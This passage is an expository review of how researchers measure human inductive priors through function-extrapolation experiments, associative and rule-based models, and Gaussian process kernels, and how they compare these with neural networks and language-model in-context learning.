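# Measuring human inductive priors with function extrapolation and iterated learning, and testing neural networks the same way

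## Why data alone do not determine how a learner generalizes

A learner generalizes when it applies what it has learned from observed cases to new ones. A child who has heard thousands of sentences can produce new ones, and a nurse who has seen the effects of several doses can guess the effect of a larger one. The observed cases never determine the answer on their own, because many rules fit all of them but disagree about new cases. Anything besides the data that makes a learner favour one generalization over another is an *inductive bias*. Cognitive scientists have developed ways to measure people's inductive biases, and researchers now apply the same tests to neural networks, which are programs that learn by adjusting many numerical weights.

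A small experiment shows how much training data can leave undetermined. DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997), in *Extrapolation*, taught undergraduates to predict how much arousal a given amount of an unknown substance causes. On each trial, a bar showed the amount on a scale from 0 to 100. The student set a second bar, on a scale from 0 to 250, to predict the arousal, and a third bar then showed the correct response. For one group, the correct response followed the line y = 2.2x + 30. All 200 training trials used amounts between 30 and 70, so these students saw only correct responses between 96 and 184.

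Now suppose the amount is 100. A student who has picked up the line and continues it answers 250. One who looks for the most similar case in memory, the amount 70, and repeats its response answers 184. It would also be possible to follow the data where there are data and to fall back on the average trained response far away from them, which gives 140. (250 happens to be the top of the response scale as well, so at this point a student can err below the line but never above it.)

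*Interpolation* is predicting for new inputs inside the range of the training inputs, and *extrapolation* is predicting for inputs outside it. The three rules make nearly the same predictions when interpolating. Some of the students trained on 50 different amounts between 30 and 70, so close together that even repeating the response to the nearest training amount would miss the line by only a unit or so. Ten thousand more trials in that range would leave the answers 250, 184 and 140 as far apart as before.

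This difficulty is not specific to numbers. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, imagine a learner who hears that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid and must propose another valid string. The example fits more than one way of generalizing. A learner who thinks of the number line might offer "3,4 -> 5", while one who goes by shared characters might offer "3,4 -> 3".

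The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the general argument in *The New Riddle of Induction*. He defined a thing as "grue" if it is green and first examined before a certain future time, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue, so the same observations support two incompatible predictions about emeralds first examined after that time: that they will be green and that they will be blue. "Regularities are where you find them, and you can find them anywhere," Goodman wrote. A learner must therefore favour some regularities over others to predict anything.

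### What the learner brings

Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, keeps the learner's contribution apart from that of the data. A *hypothesis*, h, is a candidate account of how the data arose; in the example it is a function from amounts to arousal. The *prior*, p(h), is the probability a learner gives to a hypothesis before seeing the data at hand. The *likelihood*, p(d | h), is the probability of the data d if that hypothesis is true. The *posterior*, p(h | d), is the probability of the hypothesis after the data, and Bayes' rule gives it as

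p(h | d) = p(d | h) p(h) / Σ p(d | h′) p(h′)

where the sum in the denominator runs over every hypothesis h′ under consideration and makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

A hypothetical learner might give the continuing line a prior probability of 0.7, the nearest-response rule 0.2 and the return to the average 0.1. If all three fit the training trials equally well, their likelihoods are equal and cancel out of Bayes' rule, so the posterior probabilities are also 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The training has ruled out countless other functions but hasn't changed the relative probabilities of these three, so the learner's answer at 100 depends wholly on the prior.

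The answer also depends on what the learner does with the probabilities. If this learner uses the most probable rule, it answers 250. If it averages the three predictions, weighting each by its posterior, it answers 0.7 × 250 + 0.2 × 184 + 0.1 × 140, or about 226, which none of the rules predicts. Anyone inferring people's priors from their answers therefore has to assume something about how people turn probabilities into an answer.

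One trial outside the old range could distinguish the line from the nearest-response rule. At an amount of 90, the line predicts a response of 228 and the nearest-response rule predicts 184. If responses scatter around the true function with a standard deviation of 5, an observed response of 228 favours the line by more than 10^16 to one, and the learner's initial preference between the two hardly matters. Priors are easiest to detect when there are few data or when the leading hypotheses predict the same data.

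An example in *Bayesian models as tools for exploring inductive biases*, by the psychologist Thomas Griffiths, suggests that a learner cannot do without a bias by keeping every option open. Griffiths generated noisy points from a quadratic curve and fitted them with a straight line, a quadratic, and an eighth-degree polynomial, which can bend many times. Each method picked the curve in its family with the smallest squared error. The eighth-degree polynomial came closest to the points, as it must, since its family contains the other two. But it predicted poorly between and beyond the points because it had fitted the noise.

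Griffiths then repeated the exercise on 100 samples of ten points each. The lines came out much alike from sample to sample, but their average lay far from the true curve. The eighth-degree curves were close to the truth on average and wildly different from one another. Statisticians express this by splitting the expected squared distance between the true function and the learner's guess into two terms:

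expected squared distance = bias² + variance

Here bias is the gap between the true function and the learner's average guess, and variance is the spread of the guesses around that average. The quadratic had low bias and low variance. When each sample had 100 points instead of ten, the excess variance of the eighth-degree polynomial almost disappeared, so flexibility is a disadvantage mainly when data are scarce.

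Statistical bias differs somewhat from inductive bias because it depends on the true function. The straight-line method would have had almost no statistical bias if the true function had been a line, but its inductive bias, a disposition to answer with straight lines, is the same whatever the true function is.

Under Bayes' rule, even the learner who tried to stay neutral had a prior. If the noise follows a bell curve, choosing the eighth-degree polynomial with the smallest squared error is equivalent to choosing the most probable one under a uniform prior over all such polynomials. The learner therefore expects sharply bending curves to be as likely as gentle ones, which is a substantive assumption about the world. Griffiths also describes a less drastic remedy than banning complicated curves, in which the learner keeps all the eighth-degree polynomials but gives the coefficients of higher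 powers priors more tightly concentrated around zero. This learner expects gentle curves at first but can still choose a complicated one if enough data support it.

### A prior need not be innate

A prior need not be innate, although the word suggests something present from the start and discussions of human inductive biases have often focused on what people are born with. Griffiths explicitly includes in the prior everything that affects how plausible a learner finds a hypothesis, such as experience in other domains and limits on working memory.

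Some priors are almost certainly learned, such as knowledge of how much films earn at the box office. Griffiths and his colleague Joshua Tenenbaum asked people to predict a film's total takings from what it had earned so far, and a man's lifespan from his present age. People's answers on lifespans reflected accurate knowledge of how long people live, and they combined that knowledge with the age they were given roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes. Goodman's answer to his riddle similarly appeals to past practice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, people project "green" and not "grue" because "green" is better entrenched, meaning that they have used it, or words that cover the same things, in many more past predictions.

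An experiment that finds a preference for straight lines among university students measures what those students bring to that task on that day. Evolution, schooling and the layout of the screen may all have contributed to the preference, and the experiment does not separate their effects. This is convenient for comparing people with machines, because two learners can have the same prior over functions even if one acquired it from a childhood of reaching and throwing and the other from a large collection of text.

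### Two things called a language model's prior

A language model, a neural network trained to predict the next word or word-fragment in a text, can learn in two ways, a complication that does not arise in the same form with people. Training changes the model's weights. After training, with the weights fixed, the model can also learn a task from examples in its prompt, which is called in-context learning. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, liken learning through weight changes to a closed-book exam and in-context learning to an open-book one.

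Researchers use the word "prior" for two different things in neural networks, which need separate names. *Training-time bias* is the tendency of an architecture and training procedure to favor some of the solutions that fit the training data over others. An *in-context prior* is the set of expectations a trained model shows when it learns from examples in its prompt.

Griffiths, Lake and colleagues cite estimates that a person needs roughly 10 million to 100 million words to learn a language, while large language models train on trillions. They take this difference as evidence that the models lack human-like biases when learning from scratch. Once trained, however, the models can learn a new task from a handful of examples, which makes them look rather like people. The researchers conclude that a pretrained network can have entirely different inductive biases from an untrained one.

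In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers, small versions of the architecture behind current language models, on seven images with a hidden ranking from A to G. During training, the networks judged only neighbours in the ranking, such as A against B and B against C. A network that learned only these pairs would score as well in training as one that learned the whole ranking, so the training data do not determine how a network will judge A against C.

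In one condition the ranking stayed the same throughout, so the weights could store it. These networks judged pairs not seen in training better than chance at every distance, and were more accurate the further apart the two images were in the ranking. People and animals show the same pattern. In the other condition every training sequence used new images in a new order and showed the neighbouring pairs in the context. These networks handled neighbours well but failed on the remaining pairs, except those that included an image from one end of the ranking. Those pairs require only the rule that the top item always wins and the bottom item always loses. Geerts and colleagues examined the networks' internal workings and found that they searched the context for the matching pair and copied its label.

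The two biases are distinct in this experiment but not independent, because an in-context prior depends largely on what the training contained. The second group copied in context, and copying was also the solution training had settled on, although a transitive one would have fitted equally well. Networks that were trained on linear regression with examples in their context before they were given the ranking task did infer the missing pairs.

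Ghosh and colleagues taught 18 full-sized open models artificial languages, which are sets of strings generated by a formal grammar, once by further training and once through examples in the prompt. They compared the inductive biases of the two modes by correlating the probabilities each assigned to the same strings. The biases were similar when both modes had only partly learned the language, but diverged as proficiency rose. Two Bayesian learners that differ only in their priors would normally converge as they see more data, so the divergence is a reason to doubt that learning in weights and learning in context differ only in their priors. Because the models were already pretrained, the study does not isolate the bias of the architecture itself.

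In other respects, in-context learning does behave as if it combined a prior with data. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) reports an experiment in which two models with about a billion weights each were first trained to generalize a property from one entity to a second more readily than to a third. The experimenters then gave the models prompts with examples that supported grouping the first entity with the third instead. As the examples accumulated, generalization to the third entity overtook generalization to the second, so the preference stored in the weights acted like a prior that enough evidence in the prompt could outweigh.

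Some researchers take this literally. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats in-context learning as inference over latent concepts, in which the prompt makes some concepts more probable than others and the output follows from them. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes both the Bayesian account and a rival one, in which the model's internal computation approximates gradient descent as it processes the prompt. Gradient descent is the step-by-step reduction of error that ordinary training uses. The two accounts differ about mechanism, but researchers can measure an in-context prior, meaning the expectations visible in a model's answers, without settling that dispute.

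### Imitation beyond the familiar range

An *imitator* is a system trained to reproduce what people do or say. One could be trained on the responses of the students in the arousal task, but only for amounts between 30 and 70, and match them almost perfectly in that range. An amount of 100 would be *off-distribution* for it, meaning rare or absent in its training data. The human responses it copied are compatible with a response of 250, 184 or 140 to that amount, so imitation is underspecified there, just as the original task was for the students.

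If an imitator matches the students on familiar inputs and shares their prior, it might also extrapolate in the same direction as they do on new ones. A shared prior could therefore help predict how the imitator will behave in situations for which nobody has collected human responses, but it is unclear which prior would have to match. What the imitator learns from human responses during training depends on its training-time bias, whereas a test that puts a few examples into a prompt measures its in-context prior. A match on one is weak evidence of a match on the other. It is also unclear whether agreement about bars on a screen carries over to other tasks.

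Psychologists have asked people to extrapolate functions and generalize categories, and have inferred their priors from the answers, often using Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. They have also used iterated learning, in which people form a chain and each person learns from the previous person's responses. Under certain assumptions, the responses at the end of the chain reveal the prior that its members share. More recently, researchers have given the same kinds of tasks to neural networks trained from scratch and to prompted language models, and have run iterated learning with chains of language models.

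## Experiments on how people extrapolate functions

The arousal task is a classic experiment on function learning, and many later studies have kept its basic steps. In training, students set their predictions with the arrow keys and then saw the correct level of arousal, the size of their error and a score. In the test, which followed a one-minute break, they made predictions for new amounts in the same way but without feedback. Nothing in the initial instructions had suggested that new amounts would come up.

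DeLosh and colleagues divided 108 students into nine groups of 12, which combined three functions with three sets of training amounts. One function was the line from the earlier example, y = 2.2x + 30. Another was a quadratic,

y = 210 − (x − 50)²/12

which forms an arch with its peak at an amount of 50. The remaining function was an exponential curve that climbs steeply from zero and levels off towards 200. The training range of 30 to 70 was the same for all three functions. The arch is shallow there, with responses between 177 and 210, but it falls to about 2 at amounts of 0 and 100. Students who learned the quadratic could therefore do well on the test only by giving responses far below any they had seen.

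Some students saw 8 training amounts 25 times each, others saw 20 amounts 10 times each, and others saw 50 amounts 4 times each. DeLosh and colleagues reasoned that students with a short list might memorize it and extrapolate little, while a long list might lead them to look for a rule. The number of amounts made no reliable difference to learning or extrapolation.

The students learned the line fastest and the quadratic slowest, but by the end of training the average error was 2.4 units on the 250-unit response scale. Of the 45 test amounts, 15 lay inside the training range, 15 below it and 15 above it. Inside the range the average error was 3.2 units, so students interpolated almost as accurately as they responded to the amounts they had practised. Outside it, nearly all of them gave responses well beyond any they had seen in training, and these broadly followed the shape of the function.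 But their errors were systematic. Students answered too low at both ends if they had learned the line, and too high at both ends if they had learned either of the curves.

The errors on the quadratic were large. The correct response is about 10 at both the lowest test amount (1) and the highest (99), but students who extrapolated at both ends averaged 63 and 81.

A tendency to extrapolate in a straight line would explain the errors on both curves. The quadratic and the exponential both bend downwards throughout, so a straight line that continues either curve from the edge of the training range lies above it, on either side. This doesn't explain the errors on the line itself, where extrapolating in a straight line would have been exactly right. At the top, the end of the response scale at 250 may partly explain the low responses, since the correct response at 99 is 248. But at the bottom,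 the correct response to an amount of 1 is 32, which leaves much more room above than below, and students still answered too low. DeLosh also found underestimation outside the training range in a separate study with a decreasing line.

A second experiment tested whether the instructions or the students' beliefs about arousal had produced the pattern. This time, 24 students learned a quadratic function relating a plant hormone to plant height. The experimenters told them only to learn each pair as it appeared, and did not mention any relationship between the two quantities. After 60 training trials, these students extrapolated almost exactly as the earlier ones had, with predictions that were again too high at both ends.

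### Extrapolating from stored associations

DeLosh and colleagues used the errors to test models of what the students had learned. The associative-learning model, or ALM, is a small neural network that contains no explicit function. It has one input node for each possible amount and one output node for each possible response, with an adjustable weight on the connection between every such pair. The equations below follow Busemeyer, Byun and colleagues, in *Learning Functional Relations Based on Experience With Input-Output Pairs by Humans*. An amount x activates the input nodes close to it:

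aᵢ(x) = exp(−((xᵢ − x)/σ)²)

Here xᵢ is the amount that belongs to input node i, and σ determines how widely the activation spreads. Each output node j adds up the activations that reach it, multiplied by the weights wⱼᵢ on its connections:

oⱼ(x) = Σᵢ wⱼᵢ aᵢ(x)

The model's average prediction m(x) is the mean of all possible responses yⱼ, weighted by the activity of their nodes:

m(x) = Σⱼ yⱼ oⱼ(x) / Σⱼ oⱼ(x)

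When feedback arrives, the correct response z activates the output nodes around it in the same bell-shaped way, to levels fⱼ(z). Each weight then changes in proportion to the gap between this target and the node's actual output, where α is the learning rate:

change in wⱼᵢ = α [fⱼ(z) − oⱼ(x)] aᵢ(x)

Pure association extrapolates too little because the prediction in these equations is an average of responses, and training strengthens connections only to responses at or near those the student has seen. For the quadratic, these lie roughly between 177 and 210, and an average of numbers in that range cannot be 81. An amount of 99 either activates input nodes whose connections were not trained or, if σ is large, weakly activates those near 70, which lead to a response of about 177. Spreading the activation more widely lets the model predict slightly beyond the trained responses, but it then fits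 the training data less well. DeLosh and colleagues tried a thousandfold range of settings for the spread and found none with which the model extrapolated as far as the students did.

Their own model, the extrapolation-association model or EXAM, learns in the same way as ALM but adds a rule when it responds. It matches the new amount x to a stored training amount xᵢ, with nearby amounts the most likely matches. It then retrieves the response to xᵢ and the responses to its two neighbours, and continues along the slope between them:

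y = m(xᵢ) + [m(xᵢ₊₁) − m(xᵢ₋₁)] / (xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ₋₁) × (x − xᵢ)

At the edge of the training range, where one neighbour is missing, xᵢ takes its place.

Suppose a student has learned the quadratic perfectly from the set of eight amounts and now sees an amount of 99. The closest stored amount is 69.5, with a response of 178, and its neighbour is 64, with a response of 194. The slope between them is (178 − 194)/(69.5 − 64), or about −2.9, so EXAM predicts 178 − 2.9 × 29.5, which is about 92. ALM would predict a response close to 178, while the true function gives 10. Students who extrapolated at both ends gave an average response of 81, which is much closer to EXAM's prediction than to ALM's prediction or the true value.

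DeLosh and colleagues set each model's parameters from the last 50 training trials and did not adjust them to fit the extrapolations, which made the test demanding. EXAM matched the students most closely overall. A model that learned polynomial rules reproduced the line and the quadratic exactly, so it made none of the students' errors. Another model, which learned polynomials on logarithmic scales, overshot the line at the top, where the students undershot it.

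EXAM explains the students' responses to the line less well. If it has learned the training pairs perfectly, it continues the line correctly and does not reproduce the students' underestimation. DeLosh and colleagues obtained underestimation with a lower learning rate and a wider spread, which left the responses at the edges of the range slightly too low. The model learns amounts at the edges more slowly because they benefit from feedback on neighbours on only one side. The underestimation of the line disappeared when the model used the same settings for all three functions. Even with separate settings, the model's fit to the students' responses was worse below the training range.

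### What people expect before training

How quickly people learn a function is another clue to what they expect, since a learner should need less evidence for a relationship it already considers likely. The psychologist Berndt Brehmer ran many of the early experiments in the 1970s. Busemeyer and colleagues drew on his work and others' to rank functions by difficulty. People learn increasing lines fastest, followed by other increasing functions, decreasing functions, functions that change direction once, and cyclic functions, which go up and down repeatedly. Brehmer thought people try a linear rule first, then a quadratic one, then a cubic one. When experimenters trained people on an S-shaped function with a neutral cover story, the learners' first predictions did correlate best with a straight line, and the S shape appeared only with more training.

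Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2015) note in *A rational model of function learning* that the order of difficulty also agrees with people's explicit judgments, collected by Brehmer, of how probable different kinds of relationship are. That agreement matters because slow learning could have other causes. For example, a function that turns several times might be hard to remember.

In simulations, an ALM network with no built-in expectation learns increasing and decreasing lines equally fast. But students in a 1968 experiment by Naylor and Clark learned an increasing line much faster than a decreasing one with the same amount of noise. Busemeyer and colleagues reproduced this difference by giving the network a prior for y = x. They set the initial weights so that, before any training, the network's output equalled its input. Outside the training range, where feedback barely changes the weights,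 the trained network's answers drifted back towards y = x.

In a study by Eunhee Byun, people learned five increasing functions, and a network that started from y = x predicted the wrong order of difficulty. It predicted the right order when its initial weights linked the lowest input to the lowest response, the highest input to the highest response, and the inputs in between to proportional responses. In this model, at least, the initial expectation that fits people best depends on the ranges of the two scales as well as on the direction of the relationship.

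Peter Kwantes and Andrew Neal studied extrapolation in 2006. According to Lucas and colleagues, they found that people's extrapolations tend towards functions with a positive slope and an intercept of zero, so people expect no output when there is no input. This fits the lower end of the arousal task well, because the true line gives a response of 30 at an amount of zero, and a student who expected zero there would answer too low.

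A pull towards a zero intercept fits the upper end less well. A line from zero through the middle of the training data, where an amount of 50 has a response of 140, reaches 277 at an amount of 99. That is above both the correct response and the top of the scale, so this pull alone cannot have made the students answer too low there. The ceiling on responses, incomplete learning at the edge or an expectation of a shallower slope may each have contributed, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

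### Rule learners and exemplar learners

Most of the results above are averages over many people, but DeLosh and colleagues also examined individually the 36 students who had learned the quadratic. Of these, 29 extrapolated at both ends, some of them almost perfectly. Five extrapolated below the training range but not above it. The other two did not extrapolate and repeated the responses they had learned at the edges of the training range, much as ALM would. The three groups showed no corresponding differences in training or on interpolation.

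McDaniel, Cahill and colleagues, in *Individual differences in learning and transfer*, used this contrast to classify people. *Rule learners* try to find the regularity behind the training pairs, while *exemplar learners* concentrate on remembering the pairs. Herzog and Goldwater (2025), in *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences*, included the same task in a larger battery of tests. People learned how much of one fictional substance a Martian organism releases after absorbing another. The function was V-shaped, with its minimum at an input of 100, and training covered only inputs between 80 and 120. In the test, people who continue the V give responses up to about 120, whereas those who rely on remembered pairs stay near 50 or below.

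Herzog and Goldwater had usable results from 71 people. They classified 16 as having continued the V and 43 as exemplar learners. The other 12 had extrapolated in a zigzag, as if the function changed direction every 20 units. The zigzag fits the training data as well as the V does, so these people had also found a rule. If Herzog and Goldwater had measured only the distance from the V, they would have counted these 12 as failures.

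The classification seems to carry over to other tasks. People who extrapolated by a rule were also more likely to find the rule when categorizing shapes (a correlation of 0.40) and strings of letters (0.32). McDaniel and colleagues had found that rule learners had greater working memory, which would make sense if finding a rule requires holding several trials in mind at once. But Herzog and Goldwater found practically no relationship between working memory and a person's overall tendency to use rules. Their sample was small for a study of this kind, and they are more confident that the two are distinct than that they are unrelated.

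Flat extrapolation doesn't prove that someone failed to learn a function's shape, because they may have learned it and failed to apply it. In *Extrapolation accuracy underestimates rule learning* (Said and Fischer, 2021), 511 people watched the number of bacteria in a culture fall faster and faster, typed predictions for later times, and picked which of six graphs best matched the process. Two of the graphs had the right shape, so guessing would succeed a third of the time, but 46% of the people whose typed predictions stayed flat picked the right shape. In a follow-up experiment, other people drew their predictions on a grid, and about half of the drawings qualified as rule-based, compared with fewer than a fifth of the typed predictions. The size of this gap depends on the criterion, since only 20% to 29% of the drawings qualified when Said and Fischer required the curve to get steeper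 at every step.

One person can also hold several functions at once. Lucas and colleagues describe experiments in which people learned to predict how fast a fire spreads and used different relationships depending on the kind of fire named. Kalish, Lewandowsky and Kruschke modeled such results in *Population of Linear Experts* (2004), known as POLE. The model's learner stores several straight lines and learns which to use for which inputs. In their experiments, people answered as if several lines overlapped, even when a single curve would have fitted the training data and no label distinguished the cases. If half the answers at some input follow one line and half follow another, the average lies between the two and may match nobody's answer.

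### Learning along a line and predicting across a plane

EXAM and POLE both extrapolate in straight lines. *Superspace extrapolation reveals inductive biases in function learning* (Lucas, Sterling and Kemp, 2012) introduced a task in which straight-line extrapolation does not determine the answer. The output depended on two inputs, x and y, each shown as a bar and each between 0 and 1. All 40 training examples lay along a single line through the square of possible input pairs, and the test covered the whole square. Infinitely many surfaces pass through the training points. A learner who fits flat pieces to those points has no reason to tilt them one way rather than another, so predictions for the rest of the square depend on the learner's inductive biases.

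People learned five functions in either an original or a rotated version. The function and its training points were rotated together by a quarter turn, which preserves all the distances between points but replaces one input with its complement, such as 1 − y for y. A learner who relies on distances or on flat pieces should find both versions equally hard. The average errors of the 32 people analysed, on a scale from 0 to 1, were as follows.

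| Original function | Error, original | Error, rotated |
|---|---|---|
| One input, x | 0.039 | 0.055 |
| Average of x and y | 0.071 | 0.151 |
| Product, xy | 0.092 | 0.140 |
| Difference, \|x − y\| | 0.123 | 0.247 |
| Larger of x and y | 0.046 | 0.130 |

People did reliably better on the original version of every function except the one that used one input. Many could also say what they had learned, describing the last function, for example, as "the larger of the two values". Lucas and colleagues conclude that people approach the task with a set of simple rules, some of them nonlinear. The rotated functions are no more complicated than the originals, but people seem to find it hard to think in terms of complements.

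This is strong evidence against models that extrapolate only in straight lines. When Lucas and colleagues fitted POLE to the task, its predictions depended on only one of the two inputs, unlike people's. However, for several functions people also learned the training points less well in the rotated version, so some of the difference in the table's errors may come from poorer learning rather than from extrapolation.

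### Memory, scales and labels

People extrapolate from the data as they remember them. León Villagrá, Preda and Lucas (2018), in *Data Availability and Function Extrapolation*, separated the effect of memory from that of the display. They gave 322 people a linear, quadratic or wavy function. Some saw it as bars, others as points on a graph that stayed visible, and others as points that vanished once they had been learned. The average test error, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.10 when the points stayed visible and 0.19 in each of the other two conditions. Having to remember the data therefore increased the error substantially, and showing the data as bars instead of points made little difference.

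Having to rely on memory also changed the direction of people's errors. Their answers tended to drift from the linear function, y = 0.7x + 0.2, towards y = x. A model based on Gaussian processes reproduced this drift when it kept only the last five training points, although it underestimated people's ability to continue the curved and wavy functions. Forgetting data gives the prior more influence, so someone with a weak preference for y = x and a poor memory can give the same answers as someone with a strong preference and a good memory.

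Said and Fischer also tried leaving all the earlier values on the screen as pairs of numbers, but people extrapolated no more accurately. Perhaps people benefit from seeing the shape the points form, which a list of numbers does not show.

Whether a function is a straight line also depends on the scale. In an experiment by Kyunghee Koh and David Meyer, people learned how large a movement to make in response to tones of different lengths. Linear functions were easier to learn only when the experimenters measured both quantities on logarithmic scales, where a straight line generally corresponds to a curve in ordinary units. This is less of a problem for bar lengths, because perceived length is roughly proportional to actual length. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar found that people grossly underestimate exponential growth, but much less so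 when they see it as a decreasing series.

Labels also affect what relationship people expect. If the input is a product's price and the output is its quality, people expect an increasing relationship and learn a decreasing one only slowly. Busemeyer and colleagues suggest that a sedative and a patient's activity would lead people to expect a decreasing one. Even supposedly neutral stories tend to make people expect an increasing line. The stories in the two experiments by DeLosh and colleagues were hardly neutral, since people naturally assume that more of a substance causes more arousal and that more growth hormone makes a plant taller.

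## Inferring a prior over functions from people's predictions

People's errors show that they lean towards increasing straight lines, but not how strongly, or how likely they find the alternatives. To put numbers on these expectations, researchers work backwards through Bayes' rule. They assume that people predict as a Bayesian learner would, define a family of possible priors, and look for the prior under which the predictions people actually made are most probable. If θ stands for the settings that define a prior, d for the training data and yⱼ for the predictions of person j, the quantity to maximize over n people is

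p(y₁ | d, θ) × p(y₂ | d, θ) × … × p(yₙ | d, θ)

Some researchers search for the best θ by computer, while others set a few priors by hand and check which comes closest to people's answers.

### Gaussian processes

We could give each of the three rules in the arousal example a prior probability, but we can't list every possible function. A *Gaussian process* is a probability distribution over functions that avoids such a list by specifying only what the learner expects of the outputs at any finite set of inputs. Before seeing data, the learner's beliefs about the output at one input follow a bell curve, with a mean (often zero) and a variance. Two inputs also have a covariance, which determines how much learning one output should change the learner's beliefs about the other. The *kernel*, k(x, x′), gives this covariance for every pair of inputs.

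Two kernels recur in research on function learning:

linear: k(x, x′) = 1 + xx′

radial basis function (RBF): k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2ℓ²)

Under the RBF kernel, outputs are closely related when their inputs are close and almost unrelated when they are far apart, so the learner expects smooth functions. The length scale ℓ determines how quickly the relationship fades with distance. Under the linear kernel, the relationship does not fade in this way, because a line has the same slope everywhere.

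Given training outputs y, the learner's average prediction at a new input x* is

m(x*) = k*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

K is the table of kernel values for all pairs of training inputs, and k* lists the kernel values between the new input and each training input. σ² is the variance of the noise that the learner assumes in the data. I is the identity matrix, so σ²I adds this variance only to the diagonal of K. Multiplying the last two factors gives a weight αᵢ for each training point, and the prediction is the sum of αᵢ k(xᵢ, x*) over all training points.

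Suppose a learner has seen an output of 1 at input 1 and an output of 2 at input 2, assumes no noise, and must predict the output at input 4. With the linear kernel, the rows of K are (2, 3) and (3, 5), which gives weights of −1 and 1. The kernel values between input 4 and the two training inputs are 5 and 9, so the prediction is −5 + 9 = 4. With the RBF kernel and a length scale of 1, the weights are −0.34 and 2.20, but the kernel values are only 0.011 and 0.135, so the prediction is 0.29.

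The process also gives the variance of the prediction, which is k(x*, x*) − k*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k*. The table adds a smoother RBF kernel and a prediction between the training inputs.

| Kernel | Prediction at 1.5 | Prediction at 4 | Variance at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.50 | 4.00 | 0 |
| RBF, length scale 3 | 1.52 | 2.88 | 0.14 |
| RBF, length scale 1 | 1.65 | 0.29 | 0.97 |

All three learners interpolate similarly. At input 4, the linear learner's prediction has zero variance, because two noiseless points determine a line. The learner with the short length scale predicts a value close to the prior mean of zero, with a variance close to the prior variance of 1.

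### One model for rules and similarity

Theories of function learning had long held either that people learn an explicit rule, such as a line or a polynomial, or that they generalize from similar cases, as in the associative model ALM. In *Modeling human function learning with Gaussian processes* (2008), Griffiths, Lucas and colleagues used a known mathematical result to show that a Bayesian learner can be described either way.

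If a learner considers only straight lines, f(x) = b₀ + b₁x, and has independent normal priors on b₀ and b₁ with mean 0 and variance 1, then the covariance between f(x) and f(x′) is 1 + xx′, which is the linear kernel. Fitting lines by Bayes' rule therefore gives the same predictions as a Gaussian process with that kernel. The same equivalence holds, with a different kernel, if the learner adds x², x³ or any other basic function, each with its own normal prior on its coefficient. Conversely, any kernel can be written as a weighted sum of products of basic functions, possibly infinitely many, so even the similarity-based RBF kernel is equivalent to a prior over weighted combinations of rules. A good fit by a Gaussian process therefore cannot show whether people apply rules or compare cases.

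Griffiths and colleagues then built a model with a prior over four types of function: increasing lines, decreasing lines, quadratics, and smooth functions under an RBF kernel. With inputs and outputs scaled from 0 to 1, the prior for increasing lines centres on y = x and the prior for decreasing lines on y = 1 − x. The model gives each type a prior weight, then multiplies that weight by the probability of the observed data under that type. Smooth functions can therefore still end up with the most weight if the data fit no simpler type.

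In 2015 Lucas and colleagues gave the same four types different weights, in the proportions 8 : 1 : 0.1 : 0.01. In the table, both sets of weights add up to one.

| Type of function | Weight, 2008 | Weight, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing line | 0.50 | 0.878 |
| Decreasing line | 0.40 | 0.110 |
| Quadratic | 0.09 | 0.011 |
| Smooth (RBF) | 0.01 | 0.001 |

Both teams based the weights on which functions people find more difficult, and did not fit them to the data they were testing. Lucas and colleagues took the 8-to-1 ratio from an earlier iterated-learning experiment. The weights are therefore informed guesses about the human prior, and the tests show only whether those guesses are compatible with people's behaviour.

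One test compared errors in learning 13 functions from four earlier experiments. The 2008 model's average errors had a correlation of 0.92 with people's, compared with 0.83 for ALM and between 0.45 and 0.93 for three hybrid models that learn weighted combinations of rules. But a Gaussian process that allowed only straight lines also reached 0.93, so the relative difficulty of the functions evidently does little to distinguish between priors that favour lines.

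Extrapolation separates the priors better. The next table gives the correlations between each model's extrapolations and the students' average answers in the arousal task. The EXAM model continues the local slope of stored associations.

| Model | Line | Exponential | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXAM | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.961 |
| Lines only, 2008 | 0.999 | 0.989 | 0.470 |
| Four types, 2008 | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.877 |
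| Four types, 2015 | 0.996 | 0.971 | 0.513 |
| Four types, several relationships, 2015 | 0.996 | 0.982 | 0.957 |

The column for the line is almost uninformative, because any rising straight line correlates perfectly with any other. EXAM did best on the quadratic, but its developers had optimized two parameters separately for each function, whereas Griffiths and colleagues optimized none. The 2015 weights did much worse on the quadratic than the 2008 weights. A likely reason is that the quadratic forms a shallow arch over the training range, so a learner who strongly expects lines and allows for some noise can mistake it for a noisy line.

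Lucas and colleagues recovered the fit by letting different training points belong to different relationships. A point joins an existing relationship with probability proportional to the number of points already in it, or starts a new one with probability proportional to a constant. Points with similar inputs also tend to share a relationship. The extended model reproduces the results that motivated POLE, in which people answered as if several lines overlapped. A model with a single function cannot produce these results. Lucas and colleagues did tune the extended model's noise level, smoothness and constant to raise the correlations with human data, though they used the same values for all three functions.

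Ideally, the weights would match how often each type of function occurs in people's lives. Lucas and colleagues consider that impossible to measure directly, since any count would depend on which variables people notice. As a substitute, *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) trains a model on problems that language models generate. The model's bias towards a zero intercept was comparable to people's. People had also drawn what they took to be the true function through 24 scatter plots, and the model came closer to their drawings than a comparison model did.

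### Learning the kernel from people's answers

A researcher who chooses four types by hand cannot discover a preference for any other type. In *The Human Kernel*, Wilson, Dann and colleagues (2015) instead estimated the kernel from people's extrapolations. They assumed that each person's answer is a random draw from a posterior over functions, and that people given the same problem share the same posterior. They acknowledge that the second assumption is not entirely correct, because people differ, but they were interested in the biases people share.

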